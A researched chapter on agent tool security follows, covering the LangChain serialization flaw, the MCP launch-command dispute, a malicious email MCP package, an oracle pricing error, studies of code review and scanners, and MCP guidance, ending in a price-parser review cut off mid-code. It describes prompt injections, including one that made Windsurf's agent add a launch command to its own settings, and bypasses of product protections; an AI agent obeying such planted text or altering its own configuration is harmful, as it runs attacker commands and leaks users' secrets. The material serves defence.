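Programs often save an object from memory as text and rebuild it later, a process called serialisation. The agent framework LangChain marks its own saved objects with the key `lc`. Corgea's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* explains that two LangChain functions, `dumps` and `dumpd`, saved ordinary data without escaping that key. If a user's data contained the key in the right arrangement, LangChain rebuilt the data as one of its own objects (CVE-2025-68664).

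According to Positive Technologies' *Langchain · Langchain · CVE-2025-68664*, an attacker could use this flaw to extract environment variables, which often contain passwords, and potentially to run code. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the saved data, because a prompt injection can lead the model to include the key in a reply that the application may then save and reload.

Security researcher Yarden Porat reported the fault on 4 December 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Critical LangChain Core Vulnerability* (2025), which gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* also calls it critical and says attackers can run arbitrary code. NVD's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) gives a lower score of 8.2 from the US standards institute NIST, which rated the loss of confidentiality as high, integrity as low and availability as none. An attacker who can run arbitrary code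 can usually damage all three, so NIST's analysts apparently saw leaked secrets as the main danger.

LangChain's developers fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. Outside content imitated the structure around it, as in the forged fields that Choi and colleagues studied. But escaping works here because a parser reads the result instead of a model.

A reviewer could have tested one simple property, that saving any data *x* and loading it again returns *x*:

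`loads(dumps(x)) = x`

The old code broke this rule when *x* looked like a saved object. Random test data would seldom do that, so whoever writes the test has to know about the reserved key. Tighter permissions would also have helped by keeping passwords LangChain doesn't need out of its environment variables.

### The dispute over launch commands

A host starts a local MCP server by running a command from its settings, then exchanges messages with the program over its standard input and output (stdio). The official MCP libraries run whatever command they receive. They can detect whether the program behaves like an MCP server only after starting it, so any other command will already have run.

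In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this design a critical vulnerability. The design is harmless if the application's developer writes the command, but dangerous if an outsider's text can reach the launch settings. OX Security demonstrated several ways that can happen.

| Product | Protection in place | How OX's researchers got past it |
|---|---|---|
| LangFlow | A session token | Anyone could request a token without logging in |
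| Letta | The settings page offered only remote servers | They altered the page's request, and Letta's server accepted a local launch command |
| Flowise | Only certain commands allowed, special characters removed | One of the allowed commands could run other commands |
| Windsurf | None that the user could see | A planted instruction made the agent add a launch command to its own settings file |

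The researchers ran commands on six live platforms and got a test server accepted by 9 of 11 MCP registries. They list ten vulnerable products and mark three as patched. The report's headline figures, 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, are less informative. The download count includes copies of the libraries in applications where no outsider can reach the launch settings.

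Anthropic declined to change the design. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, the only word Anthropic explicitly put on the record was "expected", and the rest of its position comes from OX. In a statement to OX, quoted in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, Anthropic said this was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio adapters. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes his own rival product, quotes similar refusals from LangChain, FastMCP, Google and Cursor.

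Anthropic has good arguments on its side. According to the Model Context Protocol's security policy, a malicious local server can already run code because the host has started it. The security firm ARMO, as reported in Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, argues that starting a server is no more dangerous than installing a software package. VentureBeat adds that filtering commands would either break the connection method or move the harmful part one layer down.

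OX's researchers replied that "developers are not security engineers" and that nobody can expect tens of thousands of them to find and fix the same problem separately. They wanted the official libraries to do one or more of the following:

- start only servers listed in a manifest, instead of running arbitrary commands,
- block high-risk programs by default,
- require developers to set a "dangerous mode" flag before the library accepts a variable command.

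They also asked registries to require security manifests signed by verified developers.

Flowise's developers filtered outside input, as Anthropic expects application developers to do, but the filter failed. A list of permitted programs in the official library would fail in the same way if it included a program that can run others. A manifest that fixes the whole command, including the arguments, is much safer because no outside text can enter the command. This would suit the purchasing agent, which uses the same few servers every day. Reviewers could search for the "dangerous mode" flag, as they can for `@assumeSafe` in TACIT, but the flag would not stop an attack.

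Anthropic is right that a function for starting programs can't determine who wrote the command. Only the application's developer knows that, so the developer has to keep outside text out of the launch settings. This can be done, since GitHub's own installation withstood OX's tests, according to SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*. But Anthropic's argument about user permission doesn't apply to Windsurf, where the command ran without the user approving the change. The libraries' maintainers could also add the flag with little work, and it would warn developers who hadn't considered the risk.

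A sandbox, which OX recommends, would have limited what the commands could do in all four products. A reviewer could have found the faults by tracing where the text of the launch command came from. In Letta, this would have required reading the server's code, because the settings page did not show that a local command was possible.

### An email tool that sent extra copies

Postmark sends email for other companies' software. In September 2025, it warned that somebody had impersonated it with a package named postmark-mcp on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. The publisher built trust over 15 versions, then added code in version 1.0.16 that secretly copied every email to an outside address. According to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*, the malicious code was a single line, and the rest came from a legitimate project of the same name.

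The untrusted input here was the package itself, which users trusted because earlier versions had worked. The assistant requested an ordinary email, and the package added the hidden recipient afterwards, so the assistant's request contained nothing suspicious. Koi Security, which discovered the theft, misdescribed the attack when it wrote that an assistant would copy everything to a stranger if the tool told it to.

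Nobody knows how many emails the publisher received. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm. Koi estimated from weekly downloads that 3,000 to 15,000 emails may have been exposed, but Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* says the real number may be smaller. Removing the package from npm did not protect people who had already installed it. They had to delete it and replace any passwords that had passed through their email.

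Koi complained that such servers run with no sandbox. A sandbox would have protected the user's files but not stopped this theft. Even if it had allowed the package to contact only Postmark's servers, the package could still have sent a hidden copy through Postmark, because it was designed to send email.

The host could have stopped the copies by letting the package send only one message, only to the recipients in the agent's request, and enforcing that limit in code outside the package. Reviewing the parser would not have helped, because the package parsed its input correctly. Comparing version 1.0.16 with the previous version would have revealed the added line, and pinning an exact version would have given someone time to make the comparison.

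### A currency price a thousand times too high

Synthetix runs a blockchain trading platform where users trade tokens that follow the price of something else, such as a currency. Programs called contracts carry out the trades automatically. In 2019 the contracts got their prices from an oracle, a program that collected them from several commercial APIs. No AI agent was involved, but the contracts acted on a false price much as an agent might.

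On 25 June 2019, one API intermittently reported a price for the Korean won that was 1,000 times too high. Synthetix said its oracle normally discarded outliers. But an earlier outage, which its error reporting had missed, had left only two APIs for the won. The oracle averaged the two prices, so the contracts presumably received a price about 500 times too high.

A third working API would have made the error easy to catch. The median of 1, 1 and 1,000 is 1, the correct price, but the average would still have been 334. With only two APIs, the oracle could detect that one was wrong but not identify which, so it should have stopped publishing a price for the won.

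A trading bot exploited the error and, according to Synthetix, made a profit of over a billion dollars in less than an hour. After users raised the alarm, the company's chief technology officer stopped the oracle, which halted all trading. The bot's owner agreed to reverse the trades in exchange for a reward, and CoinDesk (2019) quotes Synthetix's founder as saying no funds were lost. Synthetix then added more price sources and improved its error handling.

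Every program in this case used only the permissions it was supposed to have, so a sandbox would have blocked nothing. Capabilities could have capped the size of a trade, which would have limited the loss without correcting the price. If the parser read the API's false number correctly, a review of the parser would have found nothing wrong. The fault was in the helper that combined the prices, and a reviewer could have found it by asking what that helper returns when only two sources remain and they disagree.

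Synthetix had more trouble with prices afterwards. The Block's *A post-mortem* (2020) covers allegations that traders manipulated the market for the MKR token in late 2019 on an exchange that supplied Synthetix with prices, with an alleged loss of $2.5 million. More error handling would not have helped, because the exchange could accurately report the price in a manipulated market.

After the won pricing error, Synthetix named the price supplier Chainlink as a key partner in making its oracle more robust. Chainlink later supplied a wrong price for silver, which Synthetix's *Update on XAG pricing incident* attributes to human error. Synthetix then decided to build checks into its own system to handle wrong prices, whatever their cause. The purchasing company should likewise check C's quotes in its own system, since even a reliable supplier can make mistakes.

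### Why wrong values rarely appear in vulnerability records

Case reports explain how a fault works and can show that a defence fails, as Flowise's filter did. They can't show how common a fault is, because they only cover faults that somebody has noticed, reported and persuaded others to count as vulnerabilities.

Developers' views of their own responsibilities affect that last step. OX's list has CVE numbers for individual products but none for the MCP library function they share. claudenews (2026), in *The annoying part is not the bug*, comments on a fault in another developer tool, nearly identical to the one in mcp-remote. The tool's maker reportedly considered the fault outside the product's security boundary, and it got no CVE number. Scanners that compare installed software with CVE records would therefore miss it, even though it let attackers run code. This second-hand comment is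 weak evidence about the fault itself, but it illustrates how a serious fault can go unrecorded.

Wrong values are even less likely to be recorded. A summary of the Model Context Protocol's security policy lists what counts as a vulnerability, including injection, memory errors, stolen sessions and leaked tokens, but has no category for a tool that returns a false result. The policy also applies only to the project's own specification and official libraries, so it would not cover an outside firm's `get_quote`.

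Even if `parse_price` got a CVE number, its severity score would be a poor measure of the company's risk, because the usual score doesn't depend on whether the agent may spend 50 euros or 5,000. It combines how easily an attacker can reach a fault with the resulting loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. If somebody rated `parse_price` as easy to reach as the LangChain fault, with a loss of integrity only, it would score 5.3 if that loss was low and 7.5 if it was high.

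None of the six cases involves a deployed AI agent that acted on a false value. This is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because silent errors are easily left out of vulnerability records and bug reports. The Synthetix error became public because it was enormous, but a price that is 5% too low might never attract attention.

CVE records mostly cover faults that let attackers run code or steal secrets, so a company that sets its priorities by them will have good reason to use sandboxes. To learn about wrong values, it needs its own records. It could log every quote that differs from its invoice, along with the supplier's original text and the version of the helper that read it. After a few months, the company could see how often `get_quote` returns a wrong price and whether each error came from the supplier or the parser.

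## How well reviewers, scanners and fuzzers find such faults

A log of wrong quotes records only faults that have already reached the agent. To find faults earlier, the purchasing company can run scanners on the code, test it with generated inputs, or ask people to read it. Researchers usually measure these methods by planting faults and counting how many each method finds. The fault in `parse_price` doesn't follow a well-known pattern, and people and scanners both do best with faults that do.

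### Developers reviewing unfamiliar code

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) compared two faults with the same cause. They asked 146 people, most of them working programmers, to review about 140 lines of Java from a program that manages employees' vacations. For 80 participants, the code pasted the user's text into a database query, which allowed SQL injection. For the other 66, it accepted a number from the user without checking the range, and a negative number worked in the user's favour. Checking the input before using it fixes both faults.

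Participants didn't know the experiment was about security until they had finished the review. The researchers then told them the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let anyone who had missed it look again.

| Planted fault | Reviewers | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked number | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 |

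Braz and colleagues write that developers were seven times more likely to find the SQL injection, but that figure is an odds ratio. The detection rate was about three times as high, which is still a large difference. The two groups seem to have worked equally hard, since about half of each group found the ordinary bug they were also given.

The missing range check is closer to the fault in `parse_price` than the SQL injection is. Programmers learn about SQL injection from textbooks, and one participant reported considering it whenever code contains a database query. To notice the missing range check, reviewers had to imagine what a negative number would do, just as a reviewer of `parse_price` has to imagine a supplier who writes "1.250,00".

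The warning helped, though the experiment can't show by how much. Everyone who had missed the fault received the warning, so some of the 20 later finds may have come from reading the code a second time. Three people also said they had noticed the SQL injection the first time but hadn't been sure enough to report it.

A warning about security may also distract reviewers from wrong values. Nobody reported the ordinary bug during the second review. One participant explained that the first review had been about correctness and the second about security flaws. Eight of the people who missed the unchecked number had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. A misread price is only a correctness bug until an agent makes a payment based on it, so a reviewer told to look for security flaws could easily miss the fault in `parse_price`. Asking reviewers which inputs make the function return a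 wrong number would probably work better, although the experiment didn't test this.

Few developers seem to think about security without a reminder. When Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked about 180 developers what they focus on in code review, only 9 mentioned security, although 105 worked on security-sensitive software. Once the survey had raised the subject, 111 said they always consider it. Behaviour in real projects is closer to the first answer, since a study that Braz and colleagues cite found that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, concern possible security flaws.

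### More reviewers and more experience

Reviewers who know they are looking for vulnerabilities also miss some. In an earlier experiment, researchers paid 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so reviewers may differ partly in how readily they report a suspicion.

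Adding reviewers should help if they work separately. If each has a 21% chance of finding a fault, the chance that at least one finds it is 51% with three reviewers (1 − 0.79³) and 91% with ten. But this assumes that the company draws its reviewers at random from people like the participants. Colleagues who trained together and have only ever dealt with English invoices tend to miss the same faults.

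Evidence from real projects is mixed. Braz and colleagues cite several studies in which more reviews and reviewers were associated with better security, but also one in which Chromium files reviewed by more developers were more likely to contain vulnerabilities, even after the researchers allowed for file size. This may be because teams assign more people to risky code. The Chromium files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews of security fixes.

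In the 2021 experiment, participants who often reviewed code and who thought about vulnerabilities while writing their own found the planted fault more often. Attending a security course made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for the other factors. For `parse_price`, the useful experience may lie outside programming. A bookkeeper who has handled continental invoices for years would recognise the problem from one example if told that the function deletes commas.

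### A voting program and a confined browser

The mistakes above were accidental, or researchers designed them to look accidental. Someone who hides a fault on purpose can choose one that tests and reviewers are likely to miss. Bannet, Price and colleagues (2004) studied this problem in *Hack-a-Vote* using a demonstration voting system, which they also used for a course assignment at Rice University. They concluded that bugs were easy to introduce into such a system and difficult to detect in an audit.

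Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner ran a similar exercise with expert reviewers in 2007. Yee had designed Pvote, a small voting-machine program in Python, to be as secure and easy to verify as possible, and the two then planted a bug in a modified copy. Wagner describes the conditions in *The Ka-Ping challenge* (Financial Cryptography, 2013), where he invited readers to try the review themselves.

The reviewers had a good deal of help:

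- They knew that at least one bug lay within a marked region of 100 lines.
- They had a document setting out in detail why the original program was supposed to be secure.
- They could question the programmers, who played untrusted adversaries but promised true answers about anything a reviewer could check independently, such as how Python works.

A company that installs a package from a stranger has none of these advantages. Even if it suspects a fault, it doesn't know which hundred lines to read. A detection rate measured under the Pvote conditions would therefore poorly predict the results of an ordinary dependency review, though it could be a fair predictor for a review of ten lines of `parse_price` with the programmer nearby.

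Yee and Wagner chose a bug that would survive the test that election officials commonly run before a vote. The officials cast some ballots, usually at least one for each candidate, and check the totals. A company that tests `get_quote` with one order from each supplier runs much the same test. If someone had changed the helper to lower C's prices only above 1,000 euros, a test order for 400 euros would still give the right answer. Reading the code might reveal the odd condition at once, so code that has passed its tests is still worth reviewing.

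Reviewers have also examined code that they assumed to be hostile but confined by capabilities. In 2002, Wagner and Dean Tribble reviewed the DarpaBrowser, a web browser whose page renderer (the component that draws pages) ran with very few permissions. They found flaws in the confinement, but even if every flaw were fixed, the renderer would still control what the user reads. A malicious renderer could show a price of 940 where the page says 1,250, without opening a file or sending a message. A malicious `parse_price` could mislead a model in the same way.

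### What a scanner's score means

Precision is the share of a scanner's reports that are real faults, and recall is the share of real faults that it reports. Neither measures accuracy well alone, because a scanner that flags every program has perfect recall but is useless.

Scanners can have very low recall. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes a generator that assembles malicious MCP servers from modular parts, such as tools, prompts and start-up code. The researchers produced 120 servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack, and ran two open-source scanners on them. One, mcp-scan, detected 4 of the 120 (about 3%). All four had planted text in their tool descriptions. The other, AI-Infra-Guard, also had limited success.

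The 3% figure for mcp-scan depends on the test using equal numbers of every kind of attack. If planted descriptions make up most real attacks, mcp-scan would do better in practice. Servers from one generator also resemble each other, so testing ten may reveal little more than testing one. All 120 servers were malicious, so the test can't measure how often a scanner would flag a harmless one.

Other studies have measured precision. Kraishan confirmed 56% of a scanner's findings by hand, and the ToFu paper reports confirming about 80% of its fuzzer's candidates. Neither number carries over directly to other code, because precision depends on how common faults are. Suppose a company has 1,000 helpers and runs a scanner that flags 80% of faulty helpers and 10% of sound ones. If 100 of the helpers are faulty, the scanner flags 80 of them and 90 sound ones, so its precision is about 47%. If only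 10 are faulty, it flags 8 of them and 99 sound ones, and its precision falls to about 7%.

| Faulty helpers among the 1,000 | Correct reports | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |

The scanner is equally good in all three rows. Researchers often build test sets in which about half the samples are faulty, so a company with mostly sound code should expect far more false alarms than it would from the published score. If each report takes half an hour to check, the reports in the last row take 57 hours and yield 16 real faults. That might be worth it for code that can spend 5,000 euros at a time.

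### Scanners that run the code

Some scanners start a server and monitor its behaviour. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) presents one that runs tools in a sandbox with recognisable data in their environment variables, files and inputs. The scanner reports a flow when this data appears in output that would reach the model, which can show that a tool exposes a password.

Starting the servers was a large part of the work. Many failed because they needed a login or a missing program, didn't build, or never responded. The scanner completed a first, shallow pass on 35 repositories. It then reran 33 of them with calls suited to each tool's schema and found 60 flows in 12 of those.

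Each flow is good evidence that the data arrived, since somebody observed it during a run. It may not be a fault, because a tool that reads files is supposed to return their contents. The method is also little help to the company in finding wrong numbers. `parse_price` turns a marked price of "1.250,00" into 1.25, so a search for the original characters would find nothing. The search would also find nothing if the helper correctly returned 1250.

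Running the code also takes longer than reading it. Sun and colleagues timed VIPER-MCP, which combines taint analysis with real attacks through an agent, on 500 randomly chosen servers. The taint analysis took 83 seconds per server on average and the whole process about 15 minutes. At that speed, a company could scan a dozen servers in an afternoon, but scanning all 39,884 repositories from the earlier study one after another would take 14 months.

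### When two scanners disagree

Two scanners can disagree even when neither has a bug, because they apply different rules about what a tool may do. ToFu and VIPER-MCP disagreed over the script-execution tool for this reason. The company therefore has to decide whether it would allow the behaviour before it compares scanner reports.

Once reviewers have confirmed which reports are real, they can use the overlap between two scanners to estimate roughly how many faults both missed. Suppose the first scanner finds 12 real faults and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second scanner found half of the faults that the first found. If it also found half of all the faults, there are 20 in total. The two scanners found 16 different faults between them, so about 4 remain.

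The estimate of the total number of faults is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers found by each scanner and *m* is the number found by both. It assumes that a fault found by one scanner is no more likely than any other fault to be found by the second. In practice, obvious faults are easy for both to find, which makes the overlap large and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out faults that neither scanner can detect. Two taint analysers might agree on every finding, and the company would then estimate that no faults remain, even though `parse_price` still wrongly returns 1.25.

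### Two properties of a price parser

A normal test gives a function one input and compares the result with an answer that the programmer worked out beforehand. In property-based testing, the programmer instead writes a rule that must hold for a whole class of inputs, and a program generates inputs in search of one that breaks it. Two rules cover most of what the company needs from `parse_price`:

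1. For every amount *p* and every supported notation *n*, `parse_price(write(p, n))` returns *p*.
2. For every text *t* that fits no supported notation, `parse_price(t)` returns an error.

The first rule is stricter than the earlier test, which also allowed an error in place of *p*. The second rule catches a parser that guesses, but a parser that rejected everything would pass both that rule and the earlier test. The company therefore needs the first rule to make sure the parser works.

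The original `parse_price` breaks the first rule as soon as the generator tries continental notation, and in more than one way.

| Amount in euros | Continental notation | `parse_price` returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | "0,01" | 1 |
| 980.00 | "980,00" | 98,000 |
| 1,250.00 | "1.250,00" | 1.25 |
| 1,250,000.00 | "1.250.000,00" | An error |

Prices below 1,000 euros come out a hundred times too high, and prices from 1,000 euros to a million come out a thousand times too low. A programmer who had tested only C's quote might have repaired only the second error. C could then offer the goods for 900 euros and lose to A, and the company would pay 80 euros too much without anybody noticing. Property-based testing tools usually simplify a failing input, so the programmer would probably see "0,01", which makes the mistake easy to understand.

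The second rule needs a suitable generator. Most random text contains letters or symbols, and even the original `parse_price` returns an error for "q7#é", so a test with such text would pass and prove very little. If the generator uses only digits, points and commas, about 86% of random five-character texts fit none of the supported notations but still get a number from `parse_price`, so the first few tries would expose the fault.

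A third rule could be that changing the order of the quotes must not change which supplier wins. This would catch a "not a number" value among the quotes, because the result of Python's `min` then depends on the order of the list. A tester can write this rule without knowing which supplier should win.

All of these tests depend on what their author thought of. If the same person writes `write` and `parse_price` and assumes everyone marks decimals with a point, the two functions will agree and the first rule will hold despite the mistake. The company can reduce this risk by taking `write` from an established library for regional formats, or by also testing with real quotes from its suppliers. A verified parser likewise depends on its author's description.

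### Agents that write the tests

Programmers often skip property-based tests because it takes effort to think of good properties to test. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) uses an agent built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to do this work. The user names a Python file, module or function. The agent looks for properties the code should have, writes them as tests for Hypothesis, a Python library for this kind of testing, and runs them.

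When a test fails, the agent decides, guided by a rubric, whether the code or the test is wrong. If it blames the test, it revises the test and tries again. If it blames the code, it writes a report with the failing test, a short program that reproduces the problem, an explanation of why the behaviour is a bug, and sometimes a fix. The agent chooses its own targets.

The researchers ran the agent on 100 popular Python packages, and their manual review found that 56% of its reports were valid. They describe the results as diverse bugs with few false alarms, which understates the false alarms. Still, a false report from the agent is easier to reject than most scanner warnings, because it comes with a program that anyone can run.

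Whether the agent reports the fault in `parse_price` would depend largely on the function's documentation. If the comment reads "converts a supplier's price to a number", the agent might well try continental notation, since European prices are common in a language model's training data. If it reads "converts English notation", the agent could reasonably classify the failure as a false alarm. That would be correct for the function, but the company would still lose 270 euros because the mistake would be calling it on C's quotes. The company should therefore have the agent test `get_quote` as well, using a few of C's real messages.

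### Language models as reviewers

A model can also read code and report faults without writing a test. *MCPGuard* (2025) describes a scanner of this type, McpSafetyScanner, which divides the work among a hacker, an auditor and a supervisor agent. They probe an MCP server through its own tools, search for known threats related to what they find, and write a report with suggested repairs. Searching for known threats is useful for faults like vLLM's call to `eval`, but would be less useful for `parse_price` because few threat lists cover the handling of decimal commas.

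The best sign that such reviews work on serious software comes from a team that receives bug reports. In its summary for the first quarter of 2026, Chrome's security team said it was seeing a growing number of security bugs because AI models have become increasingly good at finding vulnerabilities. The team is expanding its capacity to sort reports. It has also published a guidance file that outside researchers can give their agents, and clarified which reports its reward programme accepts.

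That is strong evidence that models find real faults in code that skilled people have reviewed for years. But a rising count doesn't measure precision, or recall, since nobody knows how many bugs are left. The need for more people to sort reports suggests that sorting has become a bottleneck. Browser vulnerabilities also tend to have a recognisable form, such as a program using memory it has already released, so they are closer to the SQL injection in the first experiment than to the unchecked number.

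The company can test how well a model finds faults in the kind of code it uses by planting some, as the Pvote exercise did with human reviewers. It could take 40 sound helpers and plant a fault in 20 of them. Ten should be unsafe operations and ten should be wrong values, such as a tax rate applied twice or a date with day and month swapped, and the company should score the two types separately. Published vulnerabilities make poor test cases because the model may remember them from training.

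The model should also review each helper several times, since its answers vary. Combining the reports from several runs raises recall but usually adds false alarms. With only 20 planted faults, the model could find them all and still have a true recall as low as 83%.

A model probably knows better than most human reviewers of `parse_price` how people write prices in Germany, Switzerland and India. But to learn that supplier C lists freight in a separate field, it needs C's documentation or an example of C's answers, as a person would.

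### Where a test oracle is missing

All these methods need a test oracle, and they differ mainly in where it comes from.

| Fault | Test oracle | Methods that can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe operation | The tool must not run foreign commands, leave its folder or contact forbidden addresses | Reading the code, taint analysis, ToFu |
| Crash | The program must keep running | Any fuzzer |
| Broken property | A rule that somebody wrote for this function | Property-based testing |
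| Disagreement between parsers | Both parsers must return the same value | Running both on the same generated inputs |
| Plausible wrong value | The true value, from outside the code | Contract tests, queries with known answers, comparison with the invoice |

The first two rules apply to nearly all software, so one team can build a scanner or fuzzer that thousands of others use. Somebody has to write the third rule separately for each function, although agents now do some of that work.

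The fourth method is the easiest way to look for wrong values in a parser. The company can generate thousands of invoices with repeated names, large integers and odd capital letters, give each to the checker and the payment tool, and examine every case where the totals differ. If the totals are 940 and 1,250, they can't both be what C will charge, so the company can spot the fault without knowing the right total. The test finds nothing if both programs use the same library, or if their programmers made the same assumption.

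A wrong but plausible value breaks no rule in the code. A reviewer can see that `get_quote` takes 950 from the goods field, but needs C's terms of sale to know whether 950 is the price.

When the correct output is unknown, a tester can sometimes check how two outputs relate instead. The company could ask C for the price of the same goods twice, once delivered and once for collection. If C charges for freight but both totals are 950, the company can tell that the tool is ignoring the charge without knowing how much it is. It could also ask for ten units and then twenty, and investigate if the total stays the same.

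Relations like these are harder to find for free text. If a tool summarises a supplier's warranty terms, the company can check that the summary mentions the right supplier and number of years, but somebody has to read the original terms to find out whether it leaves out an important exception. Live data causes a different problem, because a price that was right at nine o'clock may be wrong at ten. A tester who compares the price with a second source has to record both at the same moment, or a normal price change will look like a fault.

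## Official guidance, and one helper function reviewed step by step

Official guidance on MCP covers permissions, third-party code and message formats in some detail, but barely covers well-formed results that are false. For a function like `parse_price`, the purchasing company has to add its own steps.

### What the NSA recommends

The most detailed official advice is *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, an information sheet that the US National Security Agency published in May 2026. The agency advises developers to check the inputs of every tool call against schemas, expected ranges and the setting in which the tool will use them. It also advises them to treat every output as untrusted input to the next step, even if the tool has passed a review.

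That principle would cover a price of 1.25, but of the filters the NSA lists, only application-specific rules could stop it, and the NSA gives no example of one. The other filters are length checks, searches for forbidden keywords and rate limits. The NSA mostly wants the filters to find planted prompts and code. It also describes a mathematics tool whose answers look valid while an attacker makes it read or write files, but the harm there comes from the file access, and the answers may well be right.

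The NSA recommends choosing third-party projects with active maintainers, applying the strictest available code audit, and keeping an inventory of tools with their versions and patch history. It also recommends running each tool in a sandbox and explicitly blocking each server's access to files and networks it doesn't need.

It also warns that servers can change after approval. In one demonstration, a server designed to steal WhatsApp messages showed a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use. Yet the NSA's recommendations don't include reapproving a server after it changes.

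The NSA cites sources for its six examples of security problems, which mostly involve foreign commands, stolen data and planted instructions. The example closest to a false result is a name collision, in which two tools share a name and a client may accept data from the wrong server. The agency gives no references for its advice on validation, sandboxing and output filtering, so that advice rests on its own judgement. The disclosed cases support the advice on sandboxing, since tighter permissions would have prevented or limited the damage. Keyword filters are more doubtful, since a filter for planted instructions missed every forgery in Choi and colleagues' tests.

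### OWASP and NIST

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, has a beta list of ten MCP risks. The third, tool poisoning, occurs when an adversary compromises tools "or their outputs" to feed a model malicious, misleading or biased context. This definition covers an intruder who changes C's quote to 940, but none of the ten risks covers the misreading of an honest supplier's "1.250,00". OWASP describes the list as anchored in real threats and research, but cites no cases or figures in it. Microsoft's *MCP03*, a guide to tool poisoning, opens with a tool whose description hides an instruction to send email addresses to an outside site. Developers who learn about tool poisoning from such examples will probably look for planted instructions and overlook false values.

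OWASP's *A Practical Guide for Secure MCP Server Development* is for people who build servers. FlowHunt, which sells security audits, reproduces the guide's checklist in its *MCP Security Checklist* and adds ways to test each item. The checklist requires every tool output to pass a schema check before it reaches the model, which is stricter than MCP's "SHOULD". It also requires tools to have a signature, a fixed version and formal approval. Bastion, another vendor, says in its *OWASP MCP Security Guide* that signed tool manifests are particularly hard to implement.

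The checklist also includes comparing each tool's description with its behaviour. This could expose a `get_quote` tool that is described as returning a total but leaves out freight. FlowHunt's suggested tests, however, check for hidden instructions and for read-only tools that can write. For companies that use other people's servers, OWASP's *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025) emphasises least privilege and human oversight.

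NIST is still preparing much of its guidance on agents. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reported a plan for sets of controls, some for systems with one or several agents. NIST asked for outside advice in *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026). *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that established security practices still apply but need adapting. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft from November, defines terms for attacks and countermeasures that later practice guides can use.

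NIST's most concrete advice concerns identity and permissions. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and what it is allowed to do should stay separate from what it decides to try. More than 600 responses to an earlier paper helped shape the principles. Those responses show what practitioners consider important, but they don't test whether a control works. The purchasing company already follows the principle of separation, because the model can't raise the 5,000-euro limit. This didn't prevent the mistaken payment, which was within that limit.

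### Decisions, code and permissions

The review of `parse_price` starts with the decisions that depend on the price. The price determines which supplier gets the order. If the company adopts the rule that an invoice may not exceed the quote, the price also caps what the payment tool may spend. The same response contains the invoice number, which the agent uses to choose the bill it pays. A reviewer who looked only at the price would miss that C could send the number of an older, larger bill.

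The company moves the choice of the lowest total into ordinary code, which also keeps forged quotes in product descriptions out of the comparison. The reviewer then lists the code on the path.

| Code | Permissions | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's API | None at the company | The supplier |
| Network call in `get_quote` | Can contact the three suppliers | The company |
| `parse_price` | None | The author of the package it comes from |
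| `read_quote`, which calls `parse_price` | None | The company |
| Choice of the lowest total | None | The company |
| Orchestrator | Can call both tools | The company and the framework's developers |
| `pay_invoice` | One payment of up to 5,000 euros to a listed supplier | The company |

Outsiders with no permissions at the company can change two of the four entries, and either entry can change the outcome of a purchase.

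### What the price is supposed to mean

Next, the company writes down its API contract with each supplier and asks the supplier to confirm it. For C, the contract might look like this:

| Subject | Agreed meaning |
|---|---|
| Amount | Goods and freight in separate fields, both including tax, with no other charges |
| Locale | Continental notation: points between thousands and a comma before two decimals |
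| Currency | Euros, named in every quote |
| Age | `quoted_at` is when C calculated the quote, and the price holds for 24 hours |
| No price available | An error message, never a zero or an empty text |

This may take several emails, but it is probably the most useful step, because the company's code doesn't show whether C charges extra for freight. A large supplier may not answer a small customer. In that case, the company has to work out the meaning from old quotes and invoices, and should mark each entry as an assumption.

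### The code before and after

The reviewer now reads `parse_price` and the function that calls it.

```python
def parse_price(text):
    return float(text.replace(",", ""))

def read_quote(message):
    currency = message.get("currency", "EUR")
    try:
        price = parse_price(message["goods"])
    except ValueError:
        price = 0.0
    return price, currency
```

`parse_price` guesses what a comma means. `read_quote` defaults to euros when a quote names no currency, ignores freight, and returns a price of zero for every parsing error. If C writes "price on request", the agent receives a price of zero, the lowest of all the quotes, and orders from C.

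The repaired version follows the contract:

```python
import re
from datetime import datetime, timedelta

ENGLISH = r"[0-9]{1,3}(,[0-9]{3})*\.[0-9]{2}"
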